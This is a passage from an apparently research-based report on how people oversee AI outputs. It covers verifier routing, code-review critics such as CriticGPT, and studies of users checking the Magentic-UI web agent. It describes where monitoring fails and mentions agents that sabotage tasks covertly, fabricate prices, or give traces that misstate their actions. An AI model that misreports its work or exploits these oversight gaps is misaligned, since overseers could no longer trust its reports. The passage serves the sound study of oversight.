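With the study's figures for single reviewers, *r* is 0.615 and *s* is 0.287. Even if reviews cost nothing, they would help only when *p* is above

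*s* / (*r* + *s*) = 0.287 / 0.902 = 32%,

which means a confidence below about 0.68. This assumes that *r* and *s* are the same for every sentence, which is unlikely, but the result is close to the cut-offs of 0.62 to 0.7 that worked best in the experiment. A manager who looks at a flagged step may spoil fewer right answers than someone who judges it from scratch, so her limit could be lower.

### What poor calibration does

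All of these calculations need a realistic value for *p*. Suppose an uncorrected error costs the manager an hour, so that she should review any step with more than a 4.8% chance of being wrong. The verifier reports a 2% chance for each of 100 steps, but the true chance is 10%. She reviews none of them. Reviewing them all would have taken 200 minutes and saved

100 × 0.1 × 0.7 × 60 = 420 minutes.

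If instead the verifier reports 10% when the true chance is 1%, she spends 200 minutes to save 42.

Designers can often correct such errors by comparing past scores with past results, or avoid them with conformal prediction. But even well-calibrated scores can be useless for routing. If the DeepMind verifier had assigned every sentence a confidence of 87.7%, its scores would have matched its overall accuracy but wouldn't have distinguished the doubtful sentences from the rest.

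A separate measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, measured an AUROC of 0.73 for Claude Sonnet's stated confidence and 0.68 for Gemini's. Rescaling the scores improved their calibration overall, but did not necessarily make them better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

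### Reading only the most suspicious items

Some reviewers have a fixed amount of time and start at the top of a ranked list. In *PremiseCheck*, Song, Yan and colleagues (2026) simulated this in October using peer reviewers' comments on scientific papers. A comment counts as wrong if it misstates what the paper contains, for example by complaining that an experiment is missing when it is in the appendix. Their largest collection has 6,466 comments on papers about language technology, of which 308 (4.8%) are wrong.

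Their system, PremiseCheck, uses two models. A language model rewrites each comment as a few explicit statements without reading the paper. A cheaper model then reads the paper and estimates the probability that each statement is true. The comment's score is the lowest of these probabilities, and a person checking a flagged comment sees which statement produced it. In one case, a reviewer complained that a paper did not summarise its main lessons. The system gave that statement a probability of 4%, and the paper's authors replied that every experiment section ended with such a summary.

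In the simulation, someone reads the three most suspicious comments on each paper. With PremiseCheck's ranking, they would come across an error in 40% of the papers that contain one, compared with 29% for a ranking by GPT-5.5, which read the paper and judged the comments directly.

These results are useful for a reader with little time, but most errors remain unread. Among the 5% of comments that PremiseCheck rated most suspicious, errors were two to three times as common as in a random sample, so precision was roughly 10 to 14% and recall was at most 15%. The simulation involved no people and counted an error as found if it was among the comments read.

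PremiseCheck and GPT-5.5 had nearly the same AUROC (0.69 and 0.68) when each checked all the comments of a review together. But GPT-5.5's top 5% contained hardly more errors than a random sample. Someone choosing a verifier should therefore test the few flags that people will read, since an average over the whole list may not show how poor they are.

Song and colleagues also had three people trace a sample of failures to their causes. In the sample, 58% of the false alarms occurred because the language model added to the comment, made it vaguer or changed its subject when rewriting it. VeriPlan's translated rules have a similar weakness.

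### When routing fails

Routing can add little when the AI is much better than the available people. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tried to repeat the DeepMind result on 1,586 questions about facts, long texts, specialist knowledge and deception. GPT-5-mini answered 68.9% of the test questions correctly, while the majority answer from lay reviewers was correct on 49.9%. Routing raised combined accuracy to 69.3%, a gain too small to distinguish from chance. Expert reviewers might have added more.

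Sending doubtful facts to people also fails when the AI's confidence doesn't predict whether it is right. Xu and colleagues found this on the questions about deception, where a reviewer had to decide whether someone was lying or an agent was secretly sabotaging its task. Every confidence measure they tried had an AUROC of about 0.5, no better than chance. People and the AI made different mistakes on some of these tasks. People noticed familiar signs of fraud, while the AI was better at finding sabotage hidden in routine operations, but the confidence scores couldn't be used to decide which cases to send to whom.

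The most basic failure occurs when people and the machine make the same mistakes. Suppose a verifier and a reviewer are each wrong on 100 of 1,000 steps. If their errors are unrelated, both are wrong on about 10 steps, and the reviewer could correct the verifier's other 90 or so errors. If they are wrong on the same 100 steps, *r* is zero and no routing rule can help. For example, a verifier given only names and amounts will mistake the charity donor's twelve $10 gifts for duplicates, and a tired manager looking at the same two columns may do the same.

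Real cases lie in between. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) found that people's and language models' errors tend to coincide in forecasting, and that prompting the models to reason differently did not reliably change this. Shi and colleagues collected judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items related to AI safety, including agents' plans. People's errors overlapped less with a model's than two models' errors did with each other, so a person adds more than a second model would. Sonnet was right on 65.3% of the items, and the majority answer from unaided people was right on another 12.7% that Sonnet got wrong. A router that always picked the correct one of the two would therefore have been right on 78.0%.

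Actual routers achieved almost none of this. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of data, confidence measures and types of help. Even with the best routing rule for each combination, accuracy averaged 0.3 percentage points lower than using only people or only AI, whichever was more accurate.

People's mistakes overlapped more with the AI's when it helped them. When people saw three possible answers from Sonnet, each with a short reason, their overall accuracy hardly changed, but they were right on 20.6% of the items that Sonnet got wrong, compared with 36.7% without help. The pattern was similar when Gemini broke the question into parts and filled in many of the answers. On detailed plans for unsafe actions by an agent, people recognised the danger 89.7% of the time without help, 81.2% with Sonnet's suggestions and 84.9% with Gemini's. The comparison between groups was not a strict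 experiment, so other differences between them may explain part of the drop.

Shi and colleagues suggest asking people for their own judgement before showing them any advice, but they have not yet tested this on these tasks. Asking first would not help with confident errors like the 125 in the DeepMind study, because a router that relies on confidence never sends those to a person.

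## Code review with a language-model critic

A code reviewer can see the whole change, including the parts the critic passed, so they can catch even the critic's confident mistakes if they still read those parts.

In code review, a programmer proposes a change, called a pull request. A colleague reads it, comments on lines that look wrong, and approves it or sends it back. A *critic* is a language model that writes such comments, each of which flags a problem and gives a reason.

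### The 2022 experiment on summaries

OpenAI first tested critics on summaries, in the 2022 experiment where the critics helped labelers find more planted errors. Saunders and colleagues showed each labeler eight criticisms, sorted by the model's estimate of how helpful they were. Labelers could adopt any of them with a click, and they edited only 15% of the ones they adopted.

With this help, labelers made about 50% more criticisms. Most of the extra criticisms were of minor flaws, but labelers also found more major and critical flaws. In summaries the model had written itself, they found something to criticize 78% of the time with help and 54% without.

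Assisted labelers adopted about as many criticisms from the model as unaided labelers wrote in total. Since the total rose by only half, the assisted labelers must have written roughly half as many criticisms of their own. Some of that drop is harmless, because nobody needs to write down a flaw the model has already described. But they may also have searched less, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

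### How OpenAI trained CriticGPT

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that reviews code. It reads a question and the program ChatGPT wrote in response, quotes the doubtful parts and comments on each.

To train a critic, someone has to judge whether its criticisms are good, and raters often disagreed when they had no known bug to refer to. OpenAI therefore paid contractors to plant bugs:

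1. A contractor edits one of ChatGPT's programs to insert a subtle bug, then describes the bug as if they had found it in a review.
2. The contractor runs an existing critic on the program three times and checks that it misses the bug at least once. OpenAI did not strictly enforce this rule, but it made the bugs noticeably subtler.
3. The contractor rates several criticisms of the altered program, including whether each one mentions the planted bug.
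4. A second model learns to predict these ratings, and reinforcement learning trains the critic to write criticisms that score well.

A long list of complaints is more likely to include the real bug, but also more likely to include an invented one. OpenAI controlled this trade-off with a search. CriticGPT writes four candidate criticisms, and the system keeps the best two and extends each in four ways. After three such extensions there are 4 + 3 × 8 = 28 candidates, and the system picks the one with the highest

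*R* + *λH*,

where *R* is the predicted rating and *H* is the number of passages the criticism comments on. A larger *λ* produces longer criticisms, with more real bugs and more invented ones. It plays the same role as the score at which a verifier flags a step. McAleese and colleagues do not know which setting would help people most.

### People alone, the critic alone and both together

The contractors who reviewed the programs had a median of five years' Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each. Some worked alone. Others started with CriticGPT's comments already filled in and could keep, edit, delete or add to them. Contractors then compared the resulting criticisms without knowing who had written them.

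CriticGPT caught substantially more planted bugs than people did, and so did ChatGPT without special training. Raters preferred the models' criticisms more than 80% of the time. McAleese and colleagues think the main reason is that people working alone made fewer comments. Some people also lacked knowledge of the software libraries involved, and some of the bugs were hard.

This test may favour CriticGPT, which had trained on the same kind of bug. A second test used mistakes that ChatGPT had made on its own and that a person had already caught.

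| Reviewer | Criticisms that covered all serious problems | Invented bugs and trivial complaints | Preferred to a person's criticism |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | Fewest | Fewest | – |
| CriticGPT alone | Substantially more | Most | 62.8% |
| People with CriticGPT | About as many as CriticGPT alone | In between | 60.4% |

Teams pairing a person with CriticGPT were about as thorough as CriticGPT alone and invented fewer bugs. The contractors mostly filtered the critic's comments, keeping or deleting them more often than adding their own. Raters' preference for the teams' criticisms over those people wrote alone was no stronger than their preference for CriticGPT's.

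CriticGPT also reviewed answers from ChatGPT's training data that one contractor had rated "flawless". Most were not code. When it reported a problem, a second person read the answer along with the criticism, and found a serious flaw in 24% of cases. Without criticisms, a second person marked down such answers only 6% of the time. The comparison is a little unfair, because the 24% covers only answers that the critic had flagged. In roughly three in four of those flagged answers, the second person did not find a serious flaw.

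In another test, the critic did not help significantly. Contractors had 20 minutes to decide which of two solutions to a hard contest problem was correct, without running the code. An early version of the critic commented on both solutions, but it could not find the bugs either.

The models date from 2024, and the programs were short, each in a single file. Current critics can search a whole project and run the code, so the exact figures are a poor guide to their performance.

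### Fewer flags with more of them right

OpenAI later trained a reviewer of this newer kind for Codex, its programming agent. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, explain why they accepted somewhat lower recall in return for higher precision: developers stop using a tool that raises too many false alarms. By their reasoning, a comment is worth making when

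*pS* − *V* − (1 − *p*)*A* > 0,

where *p* is the chance that the comment is right, *S* the cost it saves if so, *V* the cost of checking it, and *A* the harm done by a false alarm.

Suppose checking a comment takes five minutes and a false alarm wastes another ten. A bug that would waste an hour is worth reporting if the critic assigns more than a 21% probability that it is real. An untidy line that would waste five minutes is never worth reporting, even at a probability of 100%.

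At OpenAI, developers changed their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) analysed 278,790 review conversations in open-source projects and found that developers adopted 16.6% of the code suggestions made by AI agents, a significantly lower rate than for suggestions made by people. Adoption is a stricter measure, because a developer can fix a problem without using the suggested code. The two figures are therefore not directly comparable, and neither measures how many comments were right.

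Lower recall also leaves more bugs unflagged. Trębacz and colleagues call over-reliance "a serious risk", because teams could start to treat a review without comments as a guarantee. They report that fewer changes now need bug fixes afterwards, but give no figures.

### Where reviewers look

A critic might free reviewers from hunting for small bugs so they can study the rest of the code. It might also narrow their search to the places it flags. The best test of these two claims is the controlled experiment by Tufano and colleagues, in which developers reviewed small programs with seeded problems. Each row of the table covers 24 reviews. The number of issues that reviewers added themselves can be calculated from the other figures.

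| Starting point | Issues in the final review | Kept from the supplied review | Added by the reviewer | Different lines commented on, all reviews | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.7 | – | 7.7 | 484 | 42 min |
| GPT-4's review | 11.8 | 7.1 | 4.7 | 371 | 56 min |
| A list of every seeded problem | 9.6 | 4.0 | 5.6 | 407 | 57 min |

Reviewers who started from GPT-4's review reported more issues but found fewer on their own. Their reviews also overlapped more. A single review covered about as many lines as one done without GPT-4's, but the 24 reviews together covered 23% fewer lines. A team that assigns two reviewers to each change would therefore benefit less from the second if both started from GPT-4's review, because they would tend to look in the same places.

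GPT-4's reviews contained 42% of the seeded problems on average. Developers who started from these reviews ended up with a median of 50%, the same as developers working alone. If GPT-4 and the developers had found problems independently, and the developers had searched as hard as before, together they would have found about 50 + 0.42 × 50 = 71%. Part of the shortfall may be harmless, because GPT-4 and the developers may have found the same easy problems.

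A supplied review doesn't always make people find fewer issues, even when it changes where they look. Developers who received the full list added 5.6 issues of their own, about as many as developers working alone found beyond the seeded ones. The comparison leaves out the seeded problems that developers working alone found, typically half of an average of four per program.

GPT-4's additional comments were also less important. Two independent developers rated severity from 1 to 3. The seeded problems averaged 2.2, the developers' own additional finds 1.8, and GPT-4's 1.6. GPT-4 missed some severe bugs, such as a function that used base 8 to convert numbers to hexadecimal, which is base 16.

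The differences in time were not statistically significant, so the experiment does not show that the reviews slowed people down. Reviewers' confidence hardly differed, at 3.5 out of 5 without a supplied review and 3.7 with one from GPT-4.

Code reviewers' attention is easy to steer even without AI. Tufano and colleagues cite two experiments that show this. In one, with 106 participants, people were more likely to find bugs in the files they saw first. In the other, with 85 participants, comments from earlier reviewers helped people find certain kinds of bug they would otherwise have overlooked. Pointing people to a place in the code can therefore help them find one kind of error while drawing them away from others.

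### Whether stronger critics free attention

Many developers believe AI has shifted their attention in code review to more important matters. For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers and surveyed 2,590 at a large software company. Of those who compared their reviews with the time before AI wrote code, 71% said they now focused more on matters such as design and intent, and 14% disagreed. Most respondents also thought AI had made their reviews better and faster.

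Other answers suggest that part of the shift is forced. Changes have become larger and more numerous, and 47% said they now more often review less thoroughly than they want to, while 19% said they do so less often. Developers who used AI for reviews did not find it easier to keep up with the volume. Some interviewees concentrated on design because they trusted the AI to have dealt with the bugs, which frees attention only if the AI has done so.

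Language-model critics have become much better at finding bugs in code changes. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested review agents on 1,000 past changes from open-source projects that had each introduced a known bug. The best agent, based on Claude Opus 5, named the bug among its top five findings in 71.9% of cases. Claude Opus 4.6, released about five months earlier, did so in 47.7%.

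In half of the cases, human reviewers had caught the bug before the change was merged. In the other half, they missed it and someone found it later, so the reviewers' score is 50% by design. The agent found 79.6% of the bugs that reviewers had caught and 64.2% of those they had missed. Yang and colleagues calculate that reviewers and the agent together would catch 82.1%, the average of 100% and 64.2%.

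This calculation assumes that people who see the agent's findings still catch everything they caught without them. Tufano and colleagues' results cast doubt on that assumption. The next table compares it with the opposite extreme, in which reviewers look only at the agent's findings and recognise every correct one. The percentages are calculated from the agent's results at each list length.

| Findings shown | Bugs caught if reviewers read only the findings | Bugs caught if they also search as before |
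|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42% | 68% |
| 3 | 63% | 78% |
| 5 | 72% | 82% |
| 10 | 77% | 84% |

Narrowing matters most when the list of findings is short. With one finding, reviewers who read nothing else would do worse than reviewers without an agent. With five, they would do much better than reviewers without an agent, although narrowing would still lose them about ten percentage points. A strong critic can therefore be worth using even if it narrows the search. The table leaves out undiscovered bugs and the time spent on false alarms, which the benchmark does not measure.

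The problems the critic still misses also show where people could usefully direct the attention it frees. Agents did worse on large changes that mixed several kinds of file, and on bugs not visible in the changed lines. On two large company projects, where such bugs were more common, their performance fell by up to 25.5%. People were better than agents at noticing code that would be hard to maintain. Agents were better at finding severe bugs, so GPT-4's weakness with severe problems no longer seems typical.

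None of this shows how reviewers behave when they use a strong critic. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (October 2026) still lists controlled studies of automation bias and fatigue among reviewers as future work.

### Why people's own checks miss bugs

People who do search the unflagged code still have to recognise a bug there. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, studied how well people recognise bugs in an agent's code. Thirty-six participants each completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent while wearing eye-tracking glasses. In two tasks the agent's code was correct. In two it had a silent defect, which passed the automatic checks, and in two it had a defect that made the checks fail.

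Participants could read, edit and run the code, and the researchers had told them that the checks covered only basic functions. Participants had no separate verifier, so the study measures their trust in the agent and its passing checks, not in a critic.

The programmers failed to fix 43 (61%) of the 71 silent defects with a recorded outcome. In 34 of these 43 cases, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5. Less experienced programmers missed more defects but were not correspondingly less confident.

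Few of the failures came from doing nothing. The table shows the progress of the 71 tasks through the steps of finding and fixing a defect.

| What the participant did | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Received code with a silent defect | 71 |
| Did more than run the required checks | 65 |
| Tested a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
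| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects in other ways. In many of the unsuccessful tasks, they reran the example they had received or asked the agent to "check" the code without saying what to look for.

In one task, the code was supposed to add up a customer's charges and subtract refunds, but it ignored the refunds. Neither the supplied example nor a test with a cancelled charge would reveal this. A test with one charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. The charity's manager could similarly miss the fault in the step that removes duplicates if she tested it on two identical rows, because it would correctly delete one of them. She would need to test it on two equal gifts with different dates to expose the fault.

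A critic could probably help most at this point, by naming the rule that the code might break and suggesting a test. Help interpreting the result would also matter, because in five tasks participants produced the revealing evidence but did not realise what it meant.

Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't, but their eye movements did not reliably distinguish the two. In another eye-tracking study, *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), software engineers looked longer at code labelled as written by a language model but did not review it more thoroughly. A designer who wants to know whether a flag worked should therefore measure the bugs people find, not how long they look at the flagged lines.

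### Ways to keep people searching

Tufano and colleagues recommend that reviewers finish their own review before they see the critic's. Reviewers would then choose where to look without the critic's influence, and could use its findings to catch what they missed. The proposal is plausible, but the researchers did not test it, and they accept that it would not save time.

A language-model critic may help with code review because people and models often notice different things. *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) compared human reviewers' comments on 179 pull requests with ChatGPT's. ChatGPT raised only 10% of the points that people had made, but about 40% of its additional points were meaningful. The study suggests using the model after a manual review and plans to test how the two work together in future work.

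Developers may not want to wait for the model's review. In a field experiment at the Swedish company WirelessCar, *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) compared a tool that showed its review at the start with one that answered questions on demand. Developers generally preferred the review at the start, though this depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was. The experiment recorded preferences, so it can't show which version helped developers find more bugs.

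Hiding some of the model's output can also keep reviewers focused on their own task. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) describes Meta's test of a tool that turned reviewers' comments into suggested fixes. Reviewers felt responsible for checking these fixes as well as the original code. In a randomised trial, total review time rose by 3%, which was not statistically significant, and reviews took longer when more suggestions were shown. Meta then collapsed the fixes by default, so reviewers saw them only if they chose to.

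Feedback about past mistakes may do more to improve the quality of people's checks. After three tasks, Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants how their solutions had done. The share of silent defects they fixed then rose from 28% to 51%. They were no more likely to make additional checks, but their checks exposed the defect more often, and they were better at recognising it. Practice may explain part of the improvement, since there was no comparison group without feedback.

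A visible failure also seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of the 24 silent defects that came immediately after a task with failed checks. When a task with correct code came in between, they fixed only 1 of 11. The second figure comes from six people, so the size of the drop is uncertain. If the effect does fade this quickly, a team that plants known bugs to keep its reviewers alert would have to plant them very often.

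## Microsoft's studies of people checking a web agent's work

Someone who asks a web agent how much an annual pass would save them can't test the answer the way a programmer can test an agent's code by running it. They have to look at how the agent reached its answer or redo the search themselves. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* reports three studies of how well people check such answers and whether a better display of the agent's trace helps. Each study had 12 participants, all of whom worked at a large technology firm and were already familiar with AI agents, so they were better prepared than most users.

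### What the user controls in Magentic-UI

All three studies used the agent Magentic-UI, a research prototype. One language model draws up a plan and assigns its steps to other agents, which browse the web, write code or handle files (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, *Magentic-UI*, 2025).

The user sees the plan as a short list of plain sentences. They can edit it or ask for a new one, and the agent does nothing until they accept it. Someone who wants a charger for a Surface laptop might change Amazon to Microsoft's shop in the plan, because they know the charger is officially sold only there.

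During the run, a filter called the action guard decides which actions need the user's approval. The developers sorted the agent's actions by whether they can be undone. Uploading a file is always irreversible, so the user has to approve it. Scrolling is never irreversible, so the agent goes ahead without asking. Clicking a button is sometimes irreversible, so a language model decides for each click whether to ask the user. The guard doesn't judge whether an action is correct. If the agent reads the wrong price off a page, the guard lets it continue because nothing irreversible has happened.

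The trace appears next to the agent's browser. It describes each action in words, with a link to a screenshot, and the actions collapse when the agent finishes a step of the plan. The user can take over the browser at any time and can question the agent about its answer. The agent seldom interrupts the user, because Mozannar and colleagues told it to ask for help only after its other options had failed. They chose this rule by trying out the system, since they had no data on when an interruption is worthwhile.

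According to Microsoft's project page, *Magentic-UI*, the system still has approvals and shared planning but now uses smaller models that can run on the user's computer.

### The aquarium passes

In the first study, participants ran three tasks at the same time. The agent had to put a Hawaiian pizza in a shopping cart, list all the tuna appetizers on a recipe website, and work out how much two adults with children aged 5 and 2 would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of day tickets if they visit four times a year.

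Participants working with the agent got the pizza task wrong in one of nine completed attempts, the recipe task in five of ten, and the aquarium task in ten of twelve. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent could not find the youth price and used an estimate. Three of those six participants noticed, but none of the three found the right answer.

The question is also ambiguous, like the charity manager's "last year". The aquarium has separate prices for Washington State residents, and the agent assumed that the family lived elsewhere. Only two participants noticed this assumption, one because Magentic-UI asked about it and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment. Ticket prices also change from day to day. Three participants noticed this, and each wanted a different calculation. One wanted to use the average price, another the highest price and the third weekend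 prices.

Whether the agent assumes the family are residents seems to depend on how a website is laid out. On the Seattle Children's Museum's site, where one page shows all the prices, it consistently assumed they were residents. On the aquarium's site, where residents must tick a box, it consistently assumed they were not. This kind of choice is hard to find in a trace, because the trace has no entry for a box the agent never ticked.

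Many participants focused on the final answer, and some opened the trace only if the answer looked odd. An estimated ticket price usually wouldn't prompt them to open it, because it looks normal. Participants did not always check even when they saw a warning sign. One noticed that the agent was not on the official website and decided, "I'm just gonna trust it."

The trace could also mislead people who did read it, as programming agents' closing messages can. One participant had added garlic puffs and fries to the pizza order. The trace listed three items as added, and the participant believed it, but the cart contained only two.

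Most participants wanted to leave the agent running and come back later. When they did, they found the record long and repetitive. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues therefore looked for a shorter way to present it.

### Three ways to summarise a run

Participants in the second study, eight of whom had taken part in the first, imagined that they had returned to a finished task and had to decide whether the answer was correct. The researchers prepared three kinds of summary, each linked to screenshots with the relevant parts highlighted:

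- A flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order.
- A short text with citations justified the answer and outlined how the agent had found it.
- A list showed the task's requirements, with a tick beside each one that the agent had met, and the assumptions behind the answer.

Requirements follow from the request, so a person or a program can write them down before the run. If someone wants the price of a train ticket for Friday, the agent must look at Friday's trains. Assumptions are choices that affect the answer but are hard to foresee. For example, an agent might assume that a family buying a museum membership doesn't want to bring guests.

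Each design came with three tasks, and the agent had answered two of them wrongly and one correctly. The counts in this table are calculated from the reported percentages.

| Summary | Wrong answers recognised | Right answers accepted | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 (39%) | 11 of 12 | 6.5 min |
| Citations | 12 of 23 (52%) | 10 of 12 | 6.5 min |
| Requirements and assumptions | 15 of 23 (65%) | 12 of 12 | 8.7 min |

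The list did best, but it beat the flowchart by only six judgements. The tasks differed between designs, so some errors may have been easier to spot. People also spent longer with the list, and may have found more errors for that reason. Participants could also answer "insufficient information", which counted as correct for both wrong answers in the citation tasks but for only one of the two in each of the other designs. Nobody judged the answers from the ordinary trace alone, so the study can't show whether any of the summaries improved on it.

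When participants accepted a wrong answer, they most often explained that the agent's process seemed reasonable. One wrote, "I think I could follow a similar process as it did." A flowchart encourages this reasoning, because a sensible sequence of steps looks the same whether or not the agent carried them out properly.

The flowchart was better at exposing missing steps. In one task, the agent had to find hikes in Yellowstone that at least three people with children had recommended. One participant noticed that the flowchart had no step for checking whether a reviewer had children and correctly rejected the answer.

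The list could show what the agent had failed to find. One participant felt that the other two summaries made some results look more reliable than they were. But the list separated the answer from the steps the agent took to reach it, and some participants found it confusing. Participants went back to the full trace eight times when using the list, four times with the flowchart and twice with the citations.

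### Ticks, question marks and crosses

For the third study, the researchers combined the list with the full trace. Each requirement now had a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if the agent had not found enough information, or a red cross if something contradicted it. Readers could click icons beside each requirement and assumption to go to the highlighted evidence in the trace and the screenshots.

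Twelve new participants each judged eight finished runs, four with the ordinary trace and four with the new interface. The agent, now based on GPT-5, had got half the answers wrong. In one run, it calculated that a group would save $195 by buying annual passes to the Philadelphia Museum of Art, but the correct figure was $265. Participants had about five minutes for each run and could use the web freely.

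| | Ordinary trace | New interface | Effect size (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 35 of 48 (73%) | 37 of 48 (77%) | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Time taken to recognise a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer, out of 7 | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |

The effect size here is Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the values, with a correction for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

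The intervals are very wide. The study found no meaningful effect on accuracy, but the interval runs from a moderate decline to a large improvement. The time saved could also be due to chance. The interval for the increase in confidence only just excludes zero, and this was one of several comparisons, so the increase is a warning sign more than an established fact.

The small gain in accuracy with the new interface came from participants rejecting fewer of the agent's right answers, not from catching more of its errors. The reported averages imply that participants missed 11 of 24 wrong answers with both the ordinary trace and the new interface. They rejected two right answers with the ordinary trace and none with the new interface.

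Confidence also became a worse guide to whether people were right. The next table shows how confident participants were when they accepted an answer.

| | Answer was right | Answer was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary trace | 5.05 | 3.64 |
| New interface | 4.71 | 4.82 |

With the ordinary trace, people were less sure when they accepted a wrong answer, so doubt was a good reason to look again. With the new interface, they were about equally sure whether or not they had accepted a wrong answer. Each average comes from only 11 to 24 judgements, but if the pattern is real, a user who double-checks only when in doubt would catch fewer errors with the new interface.

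Participants relied heavily on the list of requirements. They tended to check the easy things, such as the arithmetic or whether a screenshot matched the text, and missed errors elsewhere. One person accepted answers because the plan, the requirements and the assumptions all made sense, but an agent may not have met a requirement even if the requirement is sensible.

Incomplete answers are particularly hard to detect this way. One task asked which members of Apple's board had not held top executive positions at their companies when they joined. The agent named only Susan Wagner, but two other members also belong on the list. A reader who checks the evidence about Wagner will find nothing wrong with it. One participant said they could check individual facts, but not whether the search was complete.

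The test conditions may have hidden some of the interface's benefit. Many participants redid the task themselves in the browser, which helps regardless of the interface. Several said they would not make that effort in everyday life, especially when little was at stake.

The study was also a weak test of the list of assumptions, because each task had a single accepted answer. In real use, the charity's manager could read "last year means January to December" and correct it in seconds. Three participants disagreed with some assumptions and would have changed them for their own purposes. Some wanted to edit an assumption and have the agent redo the work, which the test version did not allow. Two were suspicious when the list contained few assumptions or none, since the agent must have made some.

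### A checker that believes the agent

The researchers wrote the marks in these studies by hand, without using a verifier. They followed the agent's account, giving a requirement a green tick if the trace described it as met, whether or not this was true.

The marks could therefore reveal only problems that the agent had detected, such as a price it reported it could not find. In the charity's task, "remove duplicate rows" would still get a tick, because the agent had not detected its mistake.

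The third study thus tests a display combined with a checker that treats everything the agent reports as true. Both the bad results and the good ones might be different with a working verifier. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the false ticks contributed to people's misplaced confidence. If so, more accurate marks might do less harm. But people who understood the task had chosen the highlighted passages. An automatic system would sometimes highlight the wrong ones, which could reduce the time saved.

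The new interface added marks, highlights, links and assumptions together, so the results also can't show which of them made people more confident. In the DeepMind experiment, evidence without a verdict worked best for newcomers, so it may be worth testing the same interface with the links but without the marks.

### What an independent verifier might change

A verifier that checks the agent's claims against the screenshots could put a cross where the researchers had to put a tick. Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, describe one such system, the Universal Verifier, which Microsoft built for web tasks. It works in five main stages:

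1. A language model writes a list of requirements from the task alone. In an early version, the model wrote the list and scored the run in one go, and it tended to choose requirements that the agent had already met.
2. The system rates how relevant each screenshot is to each requirement and selects the best few.
3. It scores the requirements twice, first using only the agent's record of its actions and then with the screenshots. Where the agent's claims conflict with a screenshot, the screenshot counts.
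4. It looks for lasting changes that nobody asked for, such as an extra item in a shopping cart.
5. It decides whether a reasonable user would consider the task done.

The verifier treats a price that appears in no screenshot as a fabrication, so it would probably have caught the estimated youth price at the aquarium. It would not have settled where the family lives, because no screenshot shows that. That assumption still belongs in a list for the user to check.

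Rosset and colleagues tested the verifier on two sets of runs by Fara-7B, a small web agent. It passed only 1% of the failed runs in one set and 8% in the other. This strictness also led it to reject 32% and 31% of the successful runs, respectively.

If 20 of 100 runs failed and the verifier performed as it did on the second set, it would flag about 18 of the failures and 25 of the 80 successes, so fewer than half of the runs it flagged would be failures. These figures are for whole runs, but an interface like the one in the third study needs a reliable mark for each requirement.

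Using a stronger model in a simpler checker did not solve the problem. When Rosset and colleagues upgraded an existing checker from GPT-4o to GPT-5.2, the share of failed runs it passed in the first set fell from 45% to 10%, but the share of successful runs it rejected rose from 24% to 44%.

They also tested how people respond to the verifier's output. Reviewers judged 106 runs, with at least two people per run. Each reviewer gave a verdict before seeing the verifier's verdict and reasoning, the order that Shi and colleagues suggested for reducing over-reliance. The reviewers changed 34 (16.6%) of their verdicts on whether the task had succeeded, 31 of them from success to failure.

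One reviewer's examples suggest that many of the changes were corrections:

- The agent had to find the cheapest certified used Porsche 911 that met several conditions. It set the filters correctly, which made the reviewer trust the result, but a cheaper car was visible in the listings.
- The agent listed the services at a UPS pickup point. They sounded plausible, and the reviewer had filled the gap from general knowledge, but no screenshot showed them.
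- The agent found the right maps of Brooklyn neighbourhoods and never gave the list to the user.

A reader can quickly confirm each of these mistakes once someone points it out. In all three, the process looked sound and the mistake came at the end, which is also where participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' studies went wrong. People have been lenient towards plausible work in other settings too. An expert on Rosset and colleagues' team re-examined 30 runs that another benchmark's reviewers had passed as successful, and judged eight to be failures under the team's own guidelines.

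However, 33 of the 34 changes brought the reviewer into agreement with the verifier, and without a separate answer key, we can't tell how many were corrections and how many were deference. The verifier's scores on this set have the same problem, because Rosset and colleagues compared it with verdicts that people gave after seeing its output. The verifier rejected 62% of the runs that people first judged successful, and 35% of those they judged successful after reading its reasoning. A test of over-reliance would need some runs where the verifier is known to be wrong.

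An independent check can work without a second language model, as Kumar and colleagues' monitor does. They found that evidence from the planning stage, before the first action, distinguished failing runs from successful ones with an AUROC of 0.74. A user with several plans to approve could use a score based on this evidence to decide which to read closely.

### Preventing problems and correcting them

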